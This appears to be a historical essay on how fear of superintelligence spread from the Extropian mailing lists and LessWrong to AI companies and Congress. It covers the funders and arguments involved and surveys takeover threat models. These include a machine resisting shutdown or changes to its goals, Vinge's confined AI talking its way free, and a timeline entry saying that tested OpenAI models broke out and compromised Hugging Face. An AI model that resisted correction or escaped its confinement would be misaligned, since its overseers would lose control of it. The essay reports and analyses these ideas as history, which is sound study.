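# How concern about superintelligence became mainstream: the part played by tech funders and the rationalist movement

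## The concern, the people and what "mainstream" means

Concern about superintelligence is the view that people may build a machine intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field, and that it could drive humanity extinct or permanently take control from humans. In the 1990s, serious discussion of this idea took place on a few mailing lists. By September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, four of the main companies building advanced AI, had publicly agreed that development should slow down, while President Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", as the Miami broadcaster WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

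One explanation is that a small network brought about the change. The network consists of a few rich technologists, the rationalists (a movement that grew around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong) and the effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Many of them are also longtermists, who give heavy weight to effects on the far future when making decisions today. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, an American commentary of October 2026, finds these groups everywhere among both the people developing AI and those warning about its dangers.

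### The argument

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the first step of the argument in 1965. If engineers built a machine that outdid every human at every intellectual task, it could also design a better machine, since designing machines is an intellectual task. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Most of the later worry is about whether that condition would hold. Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

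Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the name "the Singularity" for runaway growth in intelligence at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He listed the physical extinction of humanity as "one possibility" and doubted that anyone could prevent it. He argued that laws against such machines would fail because every advance in automation brings so large an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought confinement would fail too, and compared the machine to a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his guards. Given some years of his own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

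The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes this step because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In October 2026 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will pass humans in the same sense. His answer is probably enough to show that machines could overtake people. It gives weaker support to the intelligence explosion, which also requires fast improvement, because slow experiments would hold back even a brilliant designer.

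In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a machine could be very capable without having good aims, and so could be a threat. He defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Some philosophers would object that any fully rational mind would grasp moral facts and act on them. Bostrom's answer is that a mind could lack whatever faculty grasps them and still plan superbly. The thesis concerns what is possible, not how likely engineers are to build such a mind, though Bostrom did think a goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values.

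Sand-counting becomes dangerous because some things help with almost any goal. A machine that is off cannot count sand, so it has a reason to stay on. If people change its goal, it will no longer work towards the old one, so it also has a reason to stop them. Bostrom called this "instrumental convergence" and credited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, whose 2008 list also included acquiring resources. A machine could do all this without hating humans. The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, described the danger as indifference, since people need scarce resources to live and a machine would have its own uses for them.

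An off switch is a difficult remedy to get right. Burden and his co-authors summarise a result by Nate Soares and colleagues on a machine with a shutdown button. If the machine gains too little from letting people press the button, it resists them. If it gains too much, it tries to make them press the button. If the designers balance these incentives exactly, the machine has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

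The argument assumes that the machine works by maximising something, and Burden et al. admit that humans do not obviously work that way. The argument also does not establish how likely the danger is. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a philosophical overview, holds that the stakes justify discussion even if one thinks the danger very unlikely.

### Older than the network

The network did not invent this idea, and its own members have traced it to earlier writers. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, credits Good with the first step, though its quotation stops just before his proviso that the machine be docile. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, gave a fuller history in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted under his forum name (lukeprog, 2012).

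His timeline begins in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who wanted "war to the death" against machines before they displaced humanity. In 1951 Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Good wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people, an early form of the worry about goals. By 1970 he had also seen a problem with relying on an off switch. The machine could recommend who should operate it, see that they were well paid, favour older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots.

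In the same 1970 paper, Good called for an association to study the matter. The first organisation listed in the *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, is the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded on 27 July 2000. So the network can claim credit for the institutions, much of the early money and the sharper wording of the argument about goals, but the underlying idea had been publicly available for decades.

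### The people

Ten names recur in this history.

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, set out to build a superintelligence and then changed his mind about the danger.
- Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which took the argument to a wide audience.
- Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal, was a key early funder and appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015.
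- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, started as a funder in the same period and was giving $15–20 million a year by 2021, much of it for AI safety (research and policy work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI).
- Larry Page, co-founder of Google, ran the company when it bought DeepMind; Musk names him as his opponent in a quarrel over whether machines succeeding humans would be a loss.
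- Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company, in 2010.
- Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI in 2015, broke with it and later started xAI.
- Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI with Musk and runs it.
- Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Facebook, provides with his wife Cari Tuna most of the money behind the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.
- Holden Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 and later led Open Philanthropy into funding work on AI risk.

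### Fringe and mainstream

An idea is mainstream once people outside the group that first held it, with posts, budgets or votes, have to take a position on it, even a hostile one. Most people need not believe it. We can check this by looking at who holds the view, who funds work on it, who publishes on it, who reports on it and who legislates on it. These five markers changed at different times.

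Early evidence suggests that few people held this view. In 2003 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, who himself wrote about threats to civilisation, placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025) reports a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. It describes general AI as a distant guiding idea for most researchers and a direct aim for "a small minority", who used the label artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level or above. Ten years later, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform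 humans at every task, though a one-in-ten chance is well short of expecting disaster. Bengio's estimate and the 38% figure both appear in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty and selects figures that support its case.

As an idea moves from the fringe to the mainstream, governments, universities and firms join the few private donors who fund it. In publishing, work by outsiders is a useful sign of this change. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018), published in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*, is by an ecologist in Barcelona who took the possibility seriously but disliked how its promoters framed it. One paper like that is better evidence of spread than several from Bostrom's own institute. In the press, the sign is a shift from curiosity to explanation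 for general readers. For example, *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, by the journalist Jesse Singal, included a guide to "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI dooms humanity, in autumn 2026.

Legislation is the slowest marker of mainstream concern, and as of late 2026 lawmakers had proposed far more than they had enacted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), and in November it was in committee in both chambers (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, 2026). By 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026)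 counted another three serious bills, each of which would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

By the time the word "superintelligence" reached Congress, its meaning had broadened. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines it as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence, so lawmakers and philosophers were not always discussing the same kind of system.

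| Date | Event | Bears on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Earliest posts in the public archive of the Extropians mailing list, a source of ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later published | who holds the view | lukeprog |
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute | who pays | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford | who publishes | Burden et al. |
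| 2012 | Deep neural networks begin a run of successes, starting with image recognition | progress in AI | Burden et al. |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* appears; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants and organises open letters, starts work | who publishes, who reports | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter on AI; founding of OpenAI | who holds the view | *Timeline of AI safety* |
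| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI | who pays | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | progress in AI, who reports | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2023 | Open letter calls for a pause; hundreds of prominent people sign a statement on extinction risk | who holds the view | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
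| November 2023 | First AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park; 28 countries sign a declaration | who legislates | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | who reports | Singal |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models under test break out and compromise the AI company Hugging Face | progress in AI | MeriTalk |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace; Sanders and Casar unveil their bill | who holds the view, who legislates | WLRN, Los Angeles Times |

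### The causal question and its rivals

How much would each marker have moved by late 2026 if the network had never existed? The network may only have made the same concern arrive some years earlier. It may also have shaped the concern itself, since other founders might have passed on a different worry. Pueyo complained that the literature after Yudkowsky treated superintelligence as a technical problem of giving machines the right goals and didn't question the economic system around them.

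Whether the concern is correct is a separate matter. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls the popular versions of the network's ideas absurd, but grants that their absurdity doesn't imply that "AI is fine".

The most obvious rival explanation is that people grew more worried as AI visibly improved. Burden et al. credit both Bostrom's book and the deep-learning boom with drawing in talent and funding after 2014, and do not try to separate their effects. But the network also contributed to the progress in AI. Musk helped to start OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, and a team from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that also funded AI safety work until its collapse, led a very large investment in Anthropic in 2022. If ChatGPT frightened people, the network may still be partly responsible.

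Another possibility is that scientists reached the concern through their own reasoning. Turing and Good did, and the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risk at length in a 2004 book that MIRI itself judged intellectually independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that belief in a coming singularity was so common in the AI community that it probably influenced the expert surveys Bostrom relied on. Later testimony is therefore harder to interpret, because a researcher's answer may reflect their own judgement or a belief they absorbed from their colleagues.

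The remaining rival explanation is the commercial interest of AI companies. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) reports the view of Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, that talk of a superintelligent takeover draws public and regulatory attention away from the power these firms already have. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to dismiss the warnings, but his question also raises a difficulty for the commercial explanation. A defender can answer that the companies expect weak rules, or rules that hurt smaller competitors more.

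Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic on 8 September 2026, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "This is not a marketing stunt", as quoted by Duncan (2026) in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*. A departing employee has less commercial interest in such a claim than a chief executive does. But Talking Points Memo, drawing on a newspaper profile, adds that Coxon spent formative years in London's rationalist subculture. His testimony therefore counts against the commercial explanation for the concern and in favour of the one based on the rationalist network.

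The easiest way to test explanations for the concern is to check the order of events. The Singularity Institute is fifteen years older than OpenAI, so the marketing of AI products cannot explain how the concern began, though it could explain who amplified it after 2022. Dates cannot separate the influence of *Superintelligence* from that of the deep-learning boom, because the book appeared just two years after the boom began.

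A comparison with a field that lacked the network's money would help more. The most likely candidate is AI ethics, which studies harms such as bias and discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and describes effective altruism as a major influence on it. AI ethics developed largely without those patrons. If it did about as well on the five markers, progress in AI would look like the main cause. The comparison is imperfect because AI ethics had its own funders and its researchers could point to harms that had already happened.

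The reasons people give for changing their minds are another kind of evidence. They are direct but not very reliable, because almost everyone would rather cite an argument than a friend, a party or a grant. They are most useful when someone wrote them down at the time, in a forum post or a private email, without expecting a historian or a court to read them.

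## Mailing lists and forum archives: how a small community formed the view

The oldest of these records are the messages on the Extropians mailing list. Extropians were transhumanists, who wanted people to use technology to escape limits such as ageing and death, and their politics were mostly libertarian. Critics later charged that the movement had inherited eugenic ideas. In *A double feature on the extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members. He was surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) the list had already covered in 1996.

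The number of people involved is hard to determine. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages, over fifty a day, but a few dozen frequent posters could have written nearly all of them. When list members debated the Singularity with Vinge in September 1998, the fifteen selected posts in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) came from eight writers.

### In a hurry

Yudkowsky was 17 in November 1996 and wanted superintelligence soon. *Sites*, his notice advertising his web pages, gave the interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

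Members of the list also saw rich technologists as possible funders. Sullivan (1996), in *MEDIA: Nanotechnology comment from Netscape's Andreessen in Fortune*, noted that Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape, was worth more than $100 million and could fund nanotechnology research. Five days later, in *Recruit Marc Andreessen* (Hind, 1996), members were still wondering whether anyone had his email address. Yudkowsky had lost patience and written a letter that same day. *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996) names no addressee, but the remarks it quotes back are Andreessen's from the magazine interview. Yudkowsky complained that Extropians never did anything, and wrote that human history would end in less than thirty years, which he considered good news.

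In the letter, Yudkowsky put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of 1996 at 10^12. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years at one doubling every 18 months. He then supposed that computers would take over the research. Their first doubling would take 18 months, but they would then think twice as fast, so the next would take nine months, and each one after that half as long as the one before. These times add up to 36 months, so computing power would become infinite in about 2025. Yudkowsky called the argument "totally implausible", because bacteria that keep doubling never do outweigh the world, but he added that bacteria can't think.

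If Andreessen read the letter, it did not leave him worried about AI. In a 2023 manifesto he complained that the myth of Frankenstein "haunts our nightmares" (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*). By 1996, Yudkowsky had proposed a form letter for outsiders. He expected the idea of the Singularity to spread faster than Extropian culture because it was "smaller, slimmer" and easier to remember (quoted in Finney, 1996, *Re: Extropian Form Letter*). Members were therefore already courting the wealthy and simplifying the message before Yudkowsky became concerned about superintelligence, and his own aim then was to bring it about sooner.

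In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would be safe because it would be ethical. He reasoned that most goals serve further goals, and that a mind able to question all of them would look for one that justified itself. He called that goal the Meaning of Life and thought it would be the same for every mind, as an explanation of consciousness would be. A superintelligence would find it and act on it. If it turned out that human lives had no objective meaning, he wrote, he did not care "if we get ground up for spare atoms". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published sixteen years later, contradicts the claim that intelligence leads to goodness, on which this argument depends.

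### The change of mind

In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to spend his life bringing about the future it sketched. That July he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Burden et al. give its founding mission as building safe advanced AI for the enormous good it could do. If Yudkowsky's later account is right, he still thought in the summer of 2000 that safety would take care of itself, so "safe" describes the institute's mission in 2001 better than its mission at the founding.

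That account is a series of blog posts from 2008. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes Yudkowsky's first doubt. He believed he had proved that building superintelligence was right if anything was right, so nobody could have a good reason to oppose him. Then he realized that people might want an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who funded his work, "would probably prefer not to die", and Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins a project that did what Atkins thought it did. He set out to design a fallback morality for the unlikely case that life was meaningless, which meant that for the first time he had to work out how anyone would write a morality into a machine.

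In June 2001 the institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long design for a benevolent AI. Burden et al. recount that by then Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to have the potential for nearly absolute physical power over the world. Less than a year after its founding, the institute was treating kindness as something engineers had to build in. Yet Yudkowsky still regarded this as insurance. According to *Seq Rerun Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a reader's summary of another of the 2008 posts, he adopted friendliness as a "contingency plan", which let him retreat from his old position without admitting a mistake.

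He dates the full break to 2002, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* traces it to a new idea of what intelligence is. He had been contrasting human foresight with natural selection, which produced human brains without any foresight. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a mindless device that forced certain outcomes to happen. He saw that human minds, evolution and the device all steer the future into a small part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. An AI of this type needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of those outcomes. It steers towards whatever ranks highest, whether or not the ranking is a good one. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything in reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

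Yudkowsky warned readers about his memory, saying that he couldn't stand to reread his old writing and was unsure of the order of events and even of the year. The old posts mostly support his account. The 1996 message contains a more brutal form of the argument he later ascribed to his 1997 self. His later summary omits that he had already noticed in 1996 that a machine's built-in goals might overpower any moral discovery, and that he took this as a reason *not* to build in protective rules. He did not invent the conversion for the blog, since *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004) mentions in passing his old mistake about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

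The dates are less certain. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) puts the realisation in late 2002, while a commenter under *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought most of it had happened about a year earlier. Burden et al. cannot say exactly when the institute gave up trying to build or speed up advanced AI.

The Atkinses paid for an attempt to build superintelligence, and the worry about it came afterwards, so on this evidence the first funding did not create the concern. By Yudkowsky's account, Brian Atkins influenced his thinking as a particular person who would mind being killed.

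### Teaching people to reason

After 2000, much of the discussion moved to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how much future technology a person can contemplate without alarm. In 2006 he began writing on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. Over the next few years he wrote several hundred essays there on evidence, probability and self-deception, which readers call the Sequences. In 2009 he moved them to a new forum, LessWrong.

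Yudkowsky thought AI endangered the world, but he also wrote about human reasoning. He kept meeting would-be AI builders who had clever reasons for ignoring the danger, and he had once had such reasons himself. In *My Wild and Reckless Youth* he recalls that following the ordinary rules of scientific thinking had not stopped him from making the most embarrassing mistake of his life. One reader suggested in 2008 that the blog was really a project to upgrade human thinking, though another remembered Yudkowsky denying it. Whatever the motive, writing about reasoning widened the audience, because people who doubt that machines will ever think may still want to improve their own thinking.

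Some of the lessons made it harder to dismiss a strange claim. Suppose a reader gives a claim 1 chance in 100, then meets evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by ten, from 1 to 99 to 10 to 99, which is a probability of about 9%. The claim is still probably false, but 9% is a lot if it concerns the death of everyone. Other lessons made readers less inclined to defer to respectable opinion. LessWrong's *Less Wrong 2008 articles summaries* includes a post on how voters treat criticism of their own party's politicians as treason. A reader who had absorbed both lessons would not reject the concern just because it sounded like science fiction or because sensible people laughed at it. This is an improvement in reasoning, but for superintelligence, readers still mostly had to guess both the starting probability and the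 strength of the evidence.

*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, from September 2008, shows how a lesson in reasoning could also convey a conclusion about AI. Yudkowsky begins with an argument he made in 1997. If life has no meaning, he argued, every action is worth zero. However likely that possibility is, it adds nothing to the expected value of any action, so it cannot affect the choice, and people should act as if life has meaning. Since philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to find out what the meaning is, people should build a superintelligence to find out. He argued that anyone who objected that it would kill everybody was claiming either that killing everybody is right, or that nothing is right, in which case the objection had no force.

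The argument overlooks the possibility that killing everybody is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky had assumed that any logic able to compel every mind must be what humans mean by "right". He was good at finding flaws in other people's positions and could have found this one. But people tend to ask whether they are allowed to hold a belief when they like it, and whether they are forced to hold it when they don't. He advises applying the stricter test in both cases.

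Up to this point the essay is good advice about self-deception, with an unusually honest example. Yudkowsky then adds that nobody should build a superintelligence on a best guess, because nature sets an astronomically high standard and a project either meets it or fails. This is a claim about AI, and the advice about self-deception doesn't support it, but a reader who admires the confession may well accept both. Some readers noticed this, including Tim Tyler, who commented under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that common sense suggests a range of outcomes, some better than others, rather than a simple pass or fail.

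Yudkowsky also taught through fiction, and from 2010 he published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan novel in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. In 2012 members of the community set up the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on thinking techniques.

Even so, regular readers did not agree that AI was the main danger. In 2012, Scott Alexander surveyed about 1,200 LessWrong readers and asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out over 90% of humanity before 2100. Roughly one in seven picked unfriendly AI, while nearly a quarter picked an engineered pandemic. The respondents were volunteers, and a reader might think AI less likely than a pandemic but still more important to work on. Still, the result suggests that readers did not simply adopt the opinions of the forum's founder.

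### Objections from inside

Hanson had found the weak point in the argument for an intelligence explosion by November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, had asked how superintelligences could reach an intermediate level and "just *stop* there". Hanson answered that it depends on how fast the task of getting smarter becomes harder. His answer badly undermines the calculation in the letter to Andreessen. If each doubling of computing power takes twice as much thought as the one before, machines that think twice as fast will still need 18 months for every doubling, and if each takes three times as much, progress will slow down.

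Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 in a long exchange of blog posts, which they later collected as a book. By then Hanson was asking why one project should pull so far ahead of everyone else. He imagined a firm, UberTool, that asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson wanted to know what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He argued that tools have always helped to make better tools, but useful improvements leak out or get sold, and the whole economy grows together.

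Yudkowsky replied that UberTool's engineers would have the same brains at the end as at the start, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting, so each gain would speed up the next. He also argued that a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects, since human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and similar in design, yet chimpanzees are nowhere near building cities.

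The reply shows that Hanson's economic history may be a poor guide, but it doesn't settle his 1996 question of whether an AI's improvements would come faster than the difficulty grows. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that nobody had formally modelled smarter agents producing still smarter ones. According to the wiki entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hanson was still objecting to a "local" explosion in 2014. Even if Hanson was right, people could lose control to many AI systems over decades, so his objection counts against a sudden takeover by one machine much more than against the concern as a whole.

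Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis two years later, raised a more practical difficulty in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. As he understood Yudkowsky's plan, the institute would solve friendliness before building a powerful AI. Legg thought solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so another group would build one first and the institute's work would probably not affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was not a separate part that someone could add later, and that he had seen rivals rush ahead without understanding basic problems. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. Neither reply answers Legg's objection, because whatever the winning group builds will also affect a careful group that loses the race.

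Other commenters asked for numbers, and one wanted a formal definition of "Friendly" or, failing that, "a quantitative anything". Phil Goetz compared the argument to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward is infinite. Nick Tarleton replied that the wager fails because nobody has good grounds for thinking Christianity more likely than a religion that rewards only unbelievers, and that the case for friendly AI did not have this flaw. Holden Karnofsky (2012) brought a longer critique to the forum. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* set out the institute's reasoning step by step, including the assumption that an advanced AI would act to maximise some goal. Karnofsky suggested that engineers could instead build tools that work out a plan and show it to a person, as mapping software shows a route.

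### The people missing from the archive

Only people who wrote something left a trace, and whether their writing survived depended on luck. In 2002 Dan Clemmensen told SL4 that his 1996 paper on paths to the Singularity was lost. It survives because Broderick had kept a copy, which he reposted in *Paths to the Singularity* (Broderick, 2002). Most readers of a forum never post, and people who find an argument silly usually leave without explaining why. Readers could also vote down the critics who stayed. Several of Tim Tyler's comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* have scores as low as −17. Legg's objections on the same page have positive scores, so readers may have disliked Tyler's manner more than his views.

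It is even harder to tell whether the forum persuaded people or attracted those who already agreed. According to the wiki entry *LessWrong*, many members shared Yudkowsky's interests in transhumanism, AI, the Singularity and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), but we would expect that in either case. SL4 filtered its members by its name. Yudkowsky describes persuading one AI builder that he had to take friendliness into account, but we have only Yudkowsky's word for it. The commenter who disputed his dates recalled feeling "intense relief" when *Creating Friendly AI* came out, and so was presumably worried before Yudkowsky was.

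## Interviews and biographies: how Thiel, Tallinn and DeepMind's founders met

The rich men who funded much of what came next wrote little on the mailing lists, so the evidence about them comes mainly from interviews they gave years later and from biographies built on those interviews. The biographies include Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), about Sam Altman, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), about Demis Hassabis, and Walter Isaacson's book about Elon Musk. Biographers depend on the people they interview, who tend to remember themselves favourably. A few records from the time, such as conference programmes and a charity evaluator's notes, help to check these recollections.

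### Thiel and the Singularity Summits

Hagey writes that Peter Thiel and Eliezer Yudkowsky first met in 2005, at a dinner held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. In a passage that appears in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, she writes that Thiel started funding the Singularity Institute the same year. Her book came out twenty years after the dinner, so the setting is less certain than the funding. In 2006, Thiel and Yudkowsky joined the futurist Ray Kurzweil to create the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University.

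*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* instead credits the Summit to Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director from 2004 to 2009. Both accounts can be true, since a conference needs both famous names and an organiser. But someone who read only the biographies would think the Summit was Thiel and Kurzweil's project, when it was also ordinary outreach by a small nonprofit.

The Summit ran every year until 2012, and not all its speakers were believers. In 2006 Bostrom and Drexler spoke alongside the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007 and Steven Pinker in 2012. People who would never have joined the SL4 mailing list could come to hear them and meet Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke in 2011, three years before they helped found the Future of Life Institute.

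By then Thiel's money mattered more to the institute than to its conference. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, that the institute had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year (GiveWell 2011). Thiel gave $250,000 of that, or 36% to 50% of its income. The Summit brought in slightly more than it cost. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, and research fellows got room, board and in some cases $1,500 a month. GiveWell's notes are better evidence than any of the biographies because they were written at the time, before anyone had a famous story to protect.

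### DeepMind's first investor

In 2010 Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build AGI. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had no plan B if Thiel refused, because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was more than ten years away.

Legg already knew the people around Thiel. According to Hagey, he heard Yudkowsky speak in 2000. His objections on Yudkowsky's blog in 2008 are firmer evidence. They show that he already expected powerful AI, and thought making it safe would be hard, two years before DeepMind existed. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit.

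The accounts differ on what happened next. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) write in the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and that Hassabis then went to a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house, where he saw a chessboard in the living room. Hassabis had once been the second-best player in the world under 14 and knew that Thiel loved chess. He told the reporters that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting. In Mallaby's talk, Hassabis approached Thiel at the Summit and remarked on the balance between the bishop and the knight, without mentioning his company. Thiel was intrigued and invited him to the house the next day, where Hassabis made his pitch.

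Mallaby doesn't mention Yudkowsky in his talk but seems to include him in the book. A Substack reviewer, retelling the book's account in *Book Review*, writes that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. Mallaby probably left out this step to keep the anecdote short. If so, the two versions disagree only about where the chess conversation took place, which hardly matters. Their agreement about chess is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hassabis is the obvious source for both.

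Metz and colleagues put the investment by Thiel and his venture capital firm at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. Mallaby rounds it to $2 million and says that it bought half the company, which would have made DeepMind worth about $4.5 million. According to Shortform (2026), a summary service, Mallaby told an interviewer that it was Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, who championed the deal when most people thought AI was a dead end, and that Thiel's part was to encourage his partners to make bets that others thought hopeless.

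If that is right, belief in the Singularity may have mattered less to the investment than a taste for unpopular ideas. The way Thiel's investment ended also suggests this. By late 2012, according to a detailed *Book review* of Mallaby on LessWrong, Thiel had given up on investing further because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found it bizarre that DeepMind could have seemed too mainstream in 2012. Mallaby gave a plainer explanation in his talk, that Thiel's partners wanted to know what the product was. None of these reasons concerns human extinction, and an investor in any industry might have had them.

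The founders did talk about danger, and Metz and colleagues report that they thought their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman saw no contradiction in this, since he wanted to reduce the technology's harms without pausing it. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but shared its assumption that a single careful project would be safer than several competing ones. Hassabis imagined elite scientists working in seclusion, like the Manhattan Project's physicists. He told Mallaby with some pleasure that DeepMind's first office was near the crossing where Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

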